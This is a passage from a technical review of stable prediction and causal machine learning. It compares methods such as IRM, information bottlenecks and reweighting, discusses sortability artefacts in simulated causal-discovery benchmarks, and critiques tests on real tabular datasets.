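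Results on Example 3 also depend on the number of environments. With three environments and five noisy features, there is usually a boundary that uses only noisy features and works in every training environment. No such boundary exists with about six environments, and IRMv1 and ANDMask then approached the oracle's performance. ANDMask failed again on the scrambled version, while IRMv1 did about as well as on the unscrambled one. Adding noisy features without adding environments made every method worse on Example 3.

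The scale of the noise in Example 1 is ambiguous, which matters to anyone recreating it. The printed equations give the label noise a variance of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40 in the three environments, but the oracle's errors are 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. Those errors fit a label that is the sum of five components, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the environment. Example 3 has a similar ambiguity. If its noise had a variance of 0.1, as the notation implies, even the best classifier based on the stable features would misclassify 24% of samples. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would misclassify 1.3%, which is much closer to the oracle's result.

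### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also built an image version from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label with probability 0.8 in the first training environment, 0.9 in the second and 0.1 in the test environment. A match means red for label 1 and green for label 0.

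The graph is again S → Y → V, with the digit's shape as S and its colour as V. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. In training, colour predicts it more accurately, so the best rule there follows colour whenever the two disagree.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
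| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM gave up about 17 points of training accuracy and gained about 50 in the test environment.

This case is easy in one respect, because the environments differ only in colour. The distribution of shapes is the same in all of them, both overall and for each label. Arjovsky and colleagues note that methods matching each label's feature distribution across environments could therefore do as well as IRM here, but would fail if some digits were more common in one environment. A good score on coloured digits therefore doesn't show which kind of invariance a method has learned.

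### All of the information or only part of it

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort such datasets by whether the stable features are fully or partially informative about the label. Stable features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment, and partially informative if it adds some in at least one.

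The stable features are fully informative in the three original graphs, as the first half of the stability assumption requires, but only partially informative in S → Y → V. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) restates the difference in terms of information theory. When the stable features are fully informative, any information a noisy feature has about the label is also in the stable features. When they are partially informative, a noisy feature can even carry more information about the label than they do.

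Which class a real dataset belongs to depends on where its labels come from. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the stable features in most human-labelled datasets are fully informative, because people label a picture by looking at the object. The exception is a picture so blurred that the labeller has to use the background. If an annotator labels a photograph of a dog after looking at it, the dog's ears are a cause of the label, even though being a dog caused the animal to have those ears. But if a model predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray, the disease produced the image.

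The two classes need different remedies. Suppose that S is 0 or 1, Y = S, and V usually equals S. A classifier that predicts 1 whenever S + 0.5·V is above 0.75 makes no mistakes in any training environment. It is therefore optimal in all of them, so IRM does not rule it out, however many there are. But if V is 5 in a new environment, the classifier predicts 1 whatever S is.

Ahuja and colleagues address this with an information bottleneck, which selects the representation with the least information among those that predict equally well. In this example, S and V together carry more than the one bit that S carries alone, so the bottleneck drops V. In practice, they penalise the variance of the model's output.

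The bottleneck can lead to selecting the noisy feature V when the stable features are only partially informative about Y. Suppose Y depends on two stable coin flips plus some noise, and V is a fairly accurate copy of Y. The bottleneck favors V because V carries one bit and the stable features carry two. Only the comparison of environments penalizes the use of V.

Ahuja and colleagues tested both penalties, separately and together:

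| Test | Stable features | Pooled training | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, 3 environments (mean squared error) | Partial | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 |
| Example 2, 3 environments (share misclassified) | Full | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, 6 environments (share misclassified) | Full | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Example 3, 6 environments (share misclassified) | Partial | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
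| Coloured digits (accuracy) | Partial | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits without label noise (accuracy) | Full | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |

The results mostly follow the classification. IRM helped when the stable features were partially informative, and the bottleneck helped when they were fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both when it is unknown which case applies, but the combination failed on Example 2 with six environments, where the bottleneck alone nearly solved the problem.

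### The penalty has to match the causal direction

An analyst who knows the noisy variable, V, can penalise a model for depending on it, and needs only one training environment. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right penalty depends on the causal graph. A marginal penalty pushes the model's predictions to have the same distribution for every value of V. A conditional penalty does this only among cases with the same label.

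In the coloured-digit environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time, a model that uses only shape predicts "1" for 70% of red digits and 30% of green ones (if both labels are equally common). The marginal penalty would penalise this model, although it ignores colour. Among digits whose label is 1, the model predicts "1" 75% of the time for either colour, so the conditional penalty does not penalise it.

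The reverse can happen if the features cause the label and a hidden common cause links V to the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. If book reviews tend to be more positive and book buyers tend to give more "helpful" votes, then positive sentiment predicts helpfulness without causing it. A review's quality can be independent of its sentiment, but because votes depend on both quality and the type of product, quality and sentiment become correlated among reviews with the same number of votes. The conditional penalty would then punish a model that uses only quality, so the marginal penalty is correct.

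Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews in which they controlled the strength of the spurious correlation. In each causal direction, the matching penalty gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the texts, a model for the label-causes-text case was more sensitive to the swap with the marginal penalty than with no penalty. Their theory assumes that the part of the input unaffected by V is independent of V, apart from any link through the label or selection. It therefore doesn't cover S → V, where the stable features cause V.

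*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to choose the condition from the data. It considers three conditions, each requiring one distribution to be the same in every environment: that of the representation, that of the representation given the label, or that of the label given the representation. The method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gives most weight to the one that is easiest to satisfy while still predicting well. The paper reports better accuracy on coloured digits than methods with one fixed condition achieve. But a representation of shape alone satisfies all three conditions there, so this dataset cannot confirm that the method identifies the right graph.

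### Re-estimating the noisy feature in each environment

Ignoring V makes a model stable, but it can waste useful information. In the test environment of coloured digits, colour is wrong 90% of the time, so a model that knew this could reverse it and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to learn the new relation from unlabelled test data:

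1. Use the stable features to guess a label for each test case.
2. Estimate how V relates to these guesses.
3. Correct the estimate for the known error rate of the guesses.
4. Combine the predictions from S and V.

The guesses in step 1 are random draws. If the shape implies a 75% chance of label 1, the guess is 1 with probability 0.75. Such guesses are correct for 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Among red digits in the test environment, 10% have label 1, so the share of guesses equal to 1 is 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40. The correction recovers the true share:

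(0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.10.

The method works if P(Y | S) is the same everywhere, S helps predict Y in the test environment, and S and V are independent given Y. The graph S → Y → V satisfies the last condition because Y is the middle of a chain. In experiments on coloured digits, the method reached 88.1% in the test environment, compared with 70.6% for its stable part alone and 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data.

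In the three original graphs, the same procedure would not improve on a correctly specified model, because V adds no information of its own. The procedure also needs a batch of test data before making predictions, which the stable prediction problem does not provide.

### Datasets that mix the structures

Real data may contain several kinds of noisy features at once. Ahuja and colleagues give a small example where one noisy feature is a copy of S with errors and another is a copy of Y with errors. Comparing environments rules out the copy of Y but not the copy of S. The bottleneck rules out the copy of S, so a method needs both the comparison and the bottleneck.

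Eastwood and colleagues simulated a single noisy feature, V, caused by both the stable feature S and the label Y. Pooled training classified 11.6% of test cases correctly, IRM 69.6% and their own method 88.6%. Their method's accuracy is surprising because it assumes that S and V are independent given Y, which is not true in this dataset. They suggest that the dependence may be weak in the test environment, or that the method may need only a weaker condition.

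Later simulations vary the position of the features more freely. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) places the label somewhere in a causal ordering of the features, and only the features before it are stable. Each new environment changes the mechanisms of a random subset of features but never that of the label. The dataset in *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) has two causes whose interaction determines a binary label, two features generated from the label, and one pure-noise feature. It therefore combines the product term of the 2018 and 2020 designs with arrows from the label to features, which those designs lack.

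A hidden common cause can produce partial information without any arrow from Y to V. In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an unrecorded variable Z contributes to the label and determines the noisy feature, which follows Z in one environment and −Z in the other. After the reversal, the error of ordinary regression was about 18 times its training error, whatever the sample size. This factor depends on the noise. A large-sample calculation would give about 18 if every noise term had a standard deviation of 0.2, but 3.6 if the standard deviation were 0.5.

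## Ways a simulated benchmark can mislead

A simulation can contain clues to the right answer that its designer did not intend. A method that uses such a clue does well on the benchmark but may fail on real data, where the clue is missing. Researchers have studied this problem closely in causal discovery, the task of inferring a causal graph from data, and the checks used there also work on the three-graph design.

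### Sorting variables by variance

Causal discovery algorithms are usually tested on data simulated from random graphs. The researcher draws arrows at random, gives each one a random coefficient, and computes every variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variance tends to grow along the arrows in such data. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows form no loops.) For example, if every coefficient and noise variance in the chain A → B → C is 1, then A has variance 1, B has 2 and C has 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers their causal order.

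They measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means variance gives no information about the order. Their simulations followed common practice, with 10, 30 or 50 variables, 1,000 samples, and coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in every setting.

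Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and uses LASSO to regress each one on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms that search for the graph by continuous optimisation. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances performed far worse.

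Variances in real data depend on the units of measurement. A distance measured in centimetres has 10,000 times the variance of the same distance measured in metres. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57.

### A clue that survives rescaling

In the chain above, the share of a variable's variance that its causes explain grows from 0 for A to 1/2 for B and 2/3 for C, and noise makes up the rest. Rescaling does not change these shares, but we cannot compute them without knowing the graph. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables explains. In this chain, R² is 0.50 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.67 for C, so sorting by R² puts B and C in the wrong order.

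Sorting by R² still worked well on many random graphs. The test used standardised data from 1,000 graphs with 20 variables each. In half of the graphs, every arrow was equally likely, and in the other half, a few variables had most of the arrows. When arrows were equally likely, sorting by R² matched or beat FGES, an established search algorithm, if the R² order was close to the causal order. When a few variables had most of the arrows, it beat FGES except on the graphs where the two orders agreed least.

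On the protein data, the R² order agreed fairly well with the accepted graph (0.82 on the same scale from 0 to 1), but no algorithm did well. Sorting by R² got the effect of an intervention wrong for 48 pairs of variables on average, compared with 44 for the best algorithm and 53 for a graph with no arrows.

### The same clues in the three-graph design

For stable prediction, the corresponding question is whether a method could tell stable features from noisy ones without using the label. The table gives the variance and R² of each group in the 2020 recipe with ten features, derived from the equations before selection is applied.

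| Graph | Variance of S | Variance of V | R² of S | R² of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and V independent | 0.68 | 1 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0 |
| S → V | 0.68 | 1.51 | 0.34 to 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| V → S | 1.68 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(In the S → V graph, the last noisy feature has a variance of 1.46, because its two parents are uncorrelated.)

In both linked graphs the causes have a lower variance than their effects, as in the causal discovery benchmarks. But the stable features are the causes in one graph and the effects in the other, so the rule "features with high variance are noisy" would classify every feature correctly in the first two graphs and every feature wrongly in the third. The rule is therefore of limited use to a method tested on both linked graphs. Tests on the independent graph alone would not reveal that a method relied on it, and most of the exact figures for reweighting methods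 come from that graph.

Someone who knew the recipe's constants could still identify the stable group despite the reversal. The lower-variance group is stable if its variance is near 0.68 and noisy if its variance is near 1.

Selection makes high variance a less reliable sign of V₅, the one harmful noisy feature. In the independent graph at r = 1.7, selecting samples in which V₅ is close to f(S) also removes most of V₅'s extreme values. By a rough calculation, this reduces its variance to about 0.6, similar to that of the stable features. A rule that flags high-variance features would then catch the four harmless noisy features and miss V₅.

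Scale can also affect a method that is not designed to use it. LASSO and DWR both penalise large coefficients, and a feature with a larger variance needs a smaller coefficient to have the same influence on the prediction. Unless the analyst standardises the features first, the penalty in the S → V graph is about a third lower for a noisy feature than for a stable one with the same influence. In the V → S graph, it is about a quarter lower for the stable feature. A method could therefore seem sensitive to the direction of the arrow when it is only sensitive to scale.

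The features of the 2018 recipe are all 0 or 1, so the equivalent clue is how often each feature equals 1. In the S → V graph, stable features equal 1 in 50% of samples. If the parents are the original normal draws, noisy features equal 1 in 34% of samples, or 31% if the 2 in N(0, 2) is a variance. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of each percentage is about 1.6 points, so counting the ones would separate the two groups almost perfectly. In the V → S graph, the percentages swap. The independent graph has no such clue, and none of the graphs do if the parents are binary.

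Selecting samples can introduce a faint clue by shifting a feature's distribution. In the small version of the recipe, with ten features, about 56% of labels are 1, so selecting samples by whether V₅ matches the label, at r = 0.85, raises the share of ones in V₅ from 50% to 54%.

These calculations reveal a possible leak, but they do not show that any published method used it. Neither global balancing nor DWR sorts features by variance or by how often they equal 1. The risk is greater for a method that learns from many datasets generated by the same recipe, because it could learn the recipe's constants.

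### Repairs and their side effects

Standardising the features to fix this can damage a test of stable prediction. In the earlier example, Y = S + e and Var(S) rises from 1 to 4. Standardising each environment separately makes the coefficient of S 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, even though the rule for the label is the same in both. The designer should fix one scale for each feature before selection and use it in every environment.

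Even then, the R² columns of the table would not change. R² hardly distinguishes stable from noisy features in the linked graphs, but it does in the independent graph, because only the stable features share auxiliary variables with their neighbours. Generating the noisy features with shared auxiliary variables too would remove this difference.

Causal discovery researchers have proposed several ways to generate data without these patterns. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, compared four of them with their own, and found that each leaves some pattern behind:

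| How the data are generated | Variance along the arrows | R² along the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each variable's coefficients and noise by the standard deviation it would have if its causes were independent with variance 1 (IPA) | Falls | Falls |
| Standardise each variable before generating the next (iSCM) | No trend | Falls slightly, more so in dense graphs |
| Make noise half of each variable's variance ("50-50") | No trend | Falls strongly |
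| Draw the correlations first, then find coefficients that produce them (DAG Onion) | Falls strongly | Rises slightly in sparse graphs, falls slightly in dense ones |
| Draw coefficients and noise so that each variable has variance 1 (their own method) | No trend | Falls slightly |

NOTEARS did much worse with all five repairs than with the standard data. Other rankings depended on the repair. Algorithms based on tests of conditional independence did noticeably better on the 50-50 data than on the others, probably because noise never overwhelms a causal effect there.

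Herman and colleagues consider a trend in variance unrealistic. If we leave A out of the chain A → B → C, B becomes the first variable but still has a variance of 2, so variance should not depend on how many ancestors the modeller includes. They would, however, expect a slight fall in R² in real systems. If a common cause has many effects, we can reconstruct it almost perfectly from them because their separate noise terms average out, but a common effect has noise of its own that we cannot predict from its causes.

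Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, doubt that any repair can be neutral. They point out that iSCM restricts the coefficients to a smaller range, where more of the correlations an algorithm has to detect are close to zero. They also question whether sortability is always an artefact, citing a study by Lohse and Wahl that found strong patterns in two real time-series datasets. Herman and colleagues cite the same study but stress that the two patterns were opposite extremes. These readings are compatible, because real data can be sortable even if we cannot tell in advance which way to sort it.

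In one of their experiments, which algorithm did better depended on the graph. FLOP finds only the Markov equivalence class, so they let it guess the remaining directions. DirectLiNGAM can find every direction if the noise is not normally distributed, as was the case here. FLOP still did better on random graphs with 50 variables, because very few directions were left to guess. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables, which have 50 equivalent versions.

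Another approach is to measure the clue and publish the measurement with the data. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for time-series benchmarks, reports that its raw data have an average varsortability of 0.93. On these data, sorting by variance scored 0.93 and a causal discovery algorithm scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect graph. The toolkit now includes standardised versions of the data and two control algorithms, one that sorts by variance and one that orders the variables at random. For the three-graph design, a similar control would be a regression that drops the half of the features with the highest variance. If this regression did as well as a new method, the benchmark would be too easy.

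### Which shifts the designer includes

The 2020 experiments apply the shift to a tenth of the features, which Kuang and colleagues describe as a simplification. With ten features, four of the five noisy features in the independent graph are unrelated to the label in every environment, so the stability error mainly reflects how much weight a method gives to the remaining one, V₅. A real dataset might have dozens of noisy features that each shift slightly, and a method that suppresses one strong spurious feature may not suppress many weak ones. To test this, a researcher could keep the total number of features fixed and vary how many of them shift. In the published experiments, the number of shifted features always grows with the total, so their effects can't be separated.

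The test environments run from r = −3 to r = 3, so they include a complete reversal of the training correlation. DWR's advantage depends on this severe test. In the earlier illustration, least squares had the lower average error when fewer than about a quarter of the environments were reversed.

Which method ranks higher also depends on how we combine the two error measures. If we rank the methods in that illustration by the 2018 tuning score, which adds five times the stability error to the average error, DWR scores about 0.47 + 5 × 0.012 = 0.53. Least squares would beat this only if reversed environments made up little more than 1% of the total, because even a few of them raise its stability error considerably. When one environment in ten is reversed, for example, either method can therefore rank first, depending on how the same errors are combined. Which ranking is more useful depends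 on how harmful an occasional large failure would be.

### Tuning on simulated shifts

For most methods, researchers choose settings such as the strength of a penalty by comparing errors on validation data held out from training. If these data have the same distribution as the training data, as in the linear unit tests of Aubin and colleagues, this favours settings that let the model use noisy features.

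In 2018, Kuang and colleagues built validation data with shifts in them:

1. Apply the balancing method to the training data, and treat the features with small estimated effects as noisy.
2. Resample the training data in a non-random way, so that the distribution of those features changes. Repeat this to create several different validation sets.
3. For every method, choose the settings with the lowest tuning score on these sets.

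This procedure uses no test data, and it is fair to the competing methods in that they were also tuned for stability. But the validation and test sets both shift the noisy features, so every method is tuned for the kind of change it will be tested on. This makes the test environments less "unknown" than the name of the problem suggests. Settings chosen this way might not suit an environment in which the stable features shift.

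The tuning is also somewhat circular, because the proposed method determines which features the validation sets shift. If the method wrongly estimates a small effect for a stable feature, the validation sets would shift that feature as if it were noisy, and the tuning could favour settings that ignore it. This error can happen even with perfect balancing, as in the earlier example of a label that is the product of three features. Its effect on the tuning is easy to check in a simulation, because the researcher knows which features are noisy and could build a second collection of validation sets from the true list.

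Results with both shifted and unshifted validation data would show how much of a method's advantage comes from the tuning.

A method with more combinations of settings to try has more chances to fit the validation data, so it gains more from validation sets that resemble the test. In 2020, Kuang and colleagues used grid search to choose four penalty strengths for DWR, with five possible values for each. A full grid has 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The same values would give LASSO five options for its single penalty, and least squares has no settings to tune.

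### The case for simple simulations

All of these problems would have been harder to find in real data. The variances in the table above follow from a few lines of algebra because the recipe is short and complete. Reisach and colleagues could identify the variance clue by changing only the scale of the data and rerunning the same algorithms.

Simple simulations also let researchers explain a failure. In the 2020 experiments, larger samples did not improve the least-squares coefficients of the noisy features. Kuang and colleagues knew that the true coefficients were zero and had changed only the sample size, so they could rule out a shortage of data as the cause. With a real dataset, they would not know the true coefficients, and a larger sample might come from different hospitals or later years.

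A common complaint is that researchers test new methods on toy data they designed themselves. NOTEARS was first evaluated on the standard kind of random graph, and Herman and colleagues found that this is where it far outperforms most of its rivals. Similarly, in work on stable prediction, *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* raised the correlation between stable features to 0.9, and He and colleagues reduced the noise in the S → V graph. In both papers, the new method did best on the new data. These changes make it hard to compare results between papers, though they may well have been reasonable.

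Shared tests, such as the six problems of Aubin and colleagues, solve this part of the problem, but a leak in a shared test affects everyone's results. In a 2019 competition on causal discovery in climate science, the data were strongly varsortable, and ordinary regression on the raw data outperformed causal discovery algorithms.

Kugler and colleagues recommend changing one property of the data gradually until each method fails, and publishing the failures. When they moved the noise towards a normal distribution, DirectLiNGAM became steadily worse, as its theory suggests, while FLOP was unaffected. The same approach could help explain why DWR improved stability so little in the S → V data of He and colleagues, which differed from the 2020 data in several ways at once. One could start from the 2020 recipe for S → V and lower only the standard deviation of the noise in V, from 1 to 0.3 in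 small steps, to isolate its effect.

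## What tests on real data show

The researchers who designed the simulations also tested their methods on real data, and the new method usually had the lowest error in environments unlike the training data. But in a broader comparison on 16 prediction tasks, models did better in new environments when they used every available feature than when they used only causal ones. Much of the dispute over these results is about how researchers split the data and which features they counted as causal.

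### Splitting by an attribute that may affect the outcome

Real datasets rarely come divided into environments, so researchers split them by some attribute, train on one part and test on the others.

| Data and label | Training environment | Test environments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat advertisement, like or dislike | Users aged 20–29 | Ages 20–29, 30–39, 40–49, 50 and over | Deep global balancing was about equal to its rivals at 20–29 and best in the older groups |
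| Air pollution | One US state | The same state and nine others | DWR was worse in similar states and better in dissimilar ones |
| Parkinson's symptom scores | 21 patients | The same group and three groups of 7 | Balanced subsampling was about equal to least squares in the training group and best in the others |
| House prices | Houses built 1900–1919 | Five later building periods | SVI was best in four of the five |
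| Income above $50,000 | White women | Nine other combinations of race and sex | Methods were about equal among women, and SVI was least affected among men |

The advertising test in Kuang and colleagues' 2018 paper used 107,999 responses to a handbag advertisement on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. About 14% were likes and the rest dislikes. The features included gender, number of friends, type of phone and privacy settings, all converted to 0 or 1.

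Although deep global balancing had the lowest error in the three older groups, its stability error was higher than that of the other methods. A method can be at least as good as its rival in every group and still be less stable, as these invented errors show:

| | 20–29 | 30–39 | 40–49 | 50 and over | Average error | Stability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
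| Method B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.348 | 0.036 |

Kuang and colleagues attribute the high stability error to the share of likes, which differed between age groups. When they resampled the data to give every group the same share, deep global balancing outperformed the other methods.

This correction selects samples by label, which can break the stability assumption. Suppose that P(Y | S) is the same in two age groups, but likes make up 20% of responses in the first and 10% in the second because their users differ in S. To bring both shares to 13.8%, we would have to discard likes in the first group and dislikes in the second. Users who had a 50% chance of liking the advertisement would then have a 39% chance in the first group and a 59% chance in the second. The corrected ranking is therefore weak evidence that the method learned a stable rule.

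Age is also a plausible cause of the response, since the campaign was for young women's handbags. If age is a cause, it is a stable feature, but a training set of people in their twenties contains very little information about its effect.

The tests of SVI have the same problem. One used house sales in King County, USA, split by when the house was built. SVI's lead over the other methods grew with the gap between the training and test periods. In the income test, every method did worse on men than on women. The rule linking the features to the outcome may differ between these environments. An extra bathroom may add a different amount to the price of an old house than to that of a new one, and men may earn more than women with the same recorded education and job. SVI may have handled such differences better, but a lower error doesn't show whether it selected the stable features, because nobody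 knows which ones they are.

Kuang and colleagues also ran a partly simulated test, in which they took four features of the WeChat users that had no association with the response and created a correlation by biased sample selection, with a bias rate of r = 0.6. If half of the users have one such feature, selecting on it gives a sample in which about 19% of users with the feature and 10% of those without it like the advertisement. Deep global balancing was the most stable method when the bias rate changed in the test data. The researchers knew which correlations were spurious because they had created them, so the test cannot show which correlations change outside the laboratory.

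### Air pollution in ten states

The air pollution test in the 2020 paper is closer to the stable prediction problem. Kuang and colleagues predicted the concentration of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) from temperature, humidity, air pressure, wind speed and wind direction. They trained every model on one state, chose the settings using data from that state and three others, and tested on all ten states, so only six were completely new.

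Each test state's distance from the training state was the sum of the differences between the two states' averages for each weather variable. DWR did worse than LASSO in states close to the training state and better in the most distant ones. Its error also varied the least across the ten states.

The simulations had shown the same pattern: DWR did worse than the baselines when the test correlation resembled the training one and better when it reversed. Kuang and colleagues attribute the worse results in similar states to the extra variance that reweighting introduces. When the training distribution already resembles the test distribution, reweighting has little benefit to offset that variance.

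But the pattern can occur without a noisy feature. Suppose pollution depends on one weather variable, with a slope of 1 in the training state and 0.2 in a distant state. The variable has mean 0 and variance 1 in both. A model with a slope of 1 has an excess error of 0 in the training state and 0.64 in the distant one. A model with a slope of 0.6 has an excess error of 0.16 in both. The second model is worse in the training state, better in the distant one and perfectly stable only because its slope is halfway between the two true slopes.

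Kuang and colleagues chose these weather variables because they affect pollution, so the dataset may contain no noisy features. It also lacks other likely causes of pollution, such as traffic and industry, which differ between states. The distance measure compares only averages, so two states with the same average weather would be at distance zero even if wind and temperature were positively correlated in one and negatively correlated in the other. DWR is designed to handle this kind of change.

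### Parkinson's recordings split by patient

*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* repeats the WeChat test with similar results and adds one on Parkinson's disease. The data contain about 200 voice recordings from each of 42 patients. The task is to predict a clinician's movement score and total score for symptom severity from ten features, including age, gender and measures of how unsteady the voice is. For both scores, balanced subsampling had the lowest error on the three groups of new patients, and it had lower error than global balancing in every group.

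The thousands of recordings come from far fewer patients. After age is converted to 0 or 1, age and gender have four combinations, with about five training patients in each. The test groups are even smaller. The average score of seven randomly drawn patients would have a standard deviation 38% as large as that of individual scores. The groups could therefore differ considerably by chance, and the test may measure prediction for unseen patients more than the effect of a change of environment.

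The direction of causation is also a problem. Parkinson's disease affects the voice, so most of the features are probably effects of the condition that the label measures. None of the three original graphs allows this. Balanced subsampling may still help here, but the theory behind it does not explain why.

### Causal features against all features on 16 tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causal features generalize better to a new environment, as they should if causal relations are more stable than other correlations. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a collection of datasets already divided into environments.

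They sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and a doctor's advice. In the diabetes task, the environments are groups of people with different preferred race, and the features include:

| Group | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
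| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those that may affect the label, even if the label may also affect them | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

For each set of features, they trained standard models, including tree ensembles and neural networks, as well as methods designed for changing environments. They compared the best accuracy in the training environments with the accuracy in the new one.

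In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both environments. Models with the arguably causal features came second and those with the strictly causal features third, apart from differences within the error bars. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments. In the tasks where Nastl and Hardt identified anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment.

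IRM and similar methods, which need several training environments, could run on eight of the tasks. They typically did about as well as standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features. Algorithms for finding causes automatically either failed to run or selected features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. Nastl and Hardt cite similar results from other studies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that no method designed for new environments systematically beat ordinary training on images, and Gardner and colleagues (2023) found much the same on tabular data.

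Nastl and Hardt chose each model's settings on data from the training environments. As in the linear unit tests, this could put methods such as IRM at a disadvantage. But it cannot explain the differences between the feature sets, because a model cannot use a feature it never receives.

The study leaves out global balancing, DWR and SVI, so it does not test the reweighting methods directly. But its results cast doubt on the idea behind them, because a method that finds the right features automatically is less useful if restricting a model to those features rarely helps on real data.

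### Are the causal features the stable ones?

The comparison depends on how well the hand-picked features match the stable features of the three-graph design. In half of the tasks, the causal set has five features or fewer. The causal models for predicting deaths in hospital had 5 of 7,491 features. The arguably causal set is often too large instead. It contains more than three quarters of all the features in nine of the 16 tasks, including 39 of 40 for predicting sepsis, which leaves little difference to test between it and the full set.

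The strict criterion also favours remote causes over direct ones. Education counts as a causal feature for diabetes because diabetes in later life rarely changes how long someone spent at school. Obesity does not, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. But education probably affects diabetes largely through diet and weight:

education → obesity → diabetes

This is the V → S graph, with education as V and obesity as S. The strict set thus keeps education, which may be noisy by the definition used here, and drops obesity, which is stable. A model trained on the strict set would depend on the link between education and obesity, which may differ between the racial groups that form the environments.

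The accuracy figures suggest that the causal sets are incomplete. If a causal set contained every stable feature, the first half of the stability assumption, P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S), would mean that the remaining features could not improve accuracy, given enough data and a flexible enough model. But they did improve it, even in the training environments. Either the sets leave out stable features, or this half of the assumption does not hold in these tasks.

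Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that both sets only approximate the true causes and that there may be hidden common causes. Their conclusions did not change when they tested the effect of misclassifying a single feature. This makes it unlikely that one mistake explains the results, but it does not rule out several mistakes or a cause that is missing from the data.

A missing cause can make a non-causal feature useful in every environment. Suppose that

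Y = S + U + e and V = U + w,

where the dataset contains S and V but not U. For example, Y might be a person's income, S their education, U the general level of wages in the area and V the local price of houses. High wages push up house prices, but expensive houses do not directly raise anyone's wages. Let all the variables on the right have mean 0 and variance 1 in training and be independent of one another. In the new environment, the mean of U rises by 2. These are the mean squared errors, leaving out the variance of e:

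| Model | Training environment | New environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| S and V | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Including V makes the model more accurate and more stable, because V carries information about the shift in U. This matches Nastl and Hardt's results, including the smaller drop in accuracy when models use all features. The benefit depends on the link between U and V staying the same, unlike the link between smoking and aspirin in the earlier lung cancer example.

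Imprecise measurement has a similar effect. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that a causal feature may be of little use if its measurements are very noisy. In the S → V example, where Y = S + e and V = S + u, suppose the dataset contains S + m instead of S, where m is measurement error. If S, u and m all have variance 1, the best regression gives the recorded feature and V a coefficient of 1/3 each. Including V lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.33. As in the S → Y → V graph, V's weight is correct for the training environment, so more data would not remove it. But if the link reverses to V = −S + u, the error rises to 1.22, while the error of a model without V stays at 0.50.

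The simulations record every stable feature exactly, so they exclude both cases. In real data, we should expect noisy features to improve predictions in the training environment. Whether they also help elsewhere depends on how much their link to the missing information changes.

### How large a shift has to be

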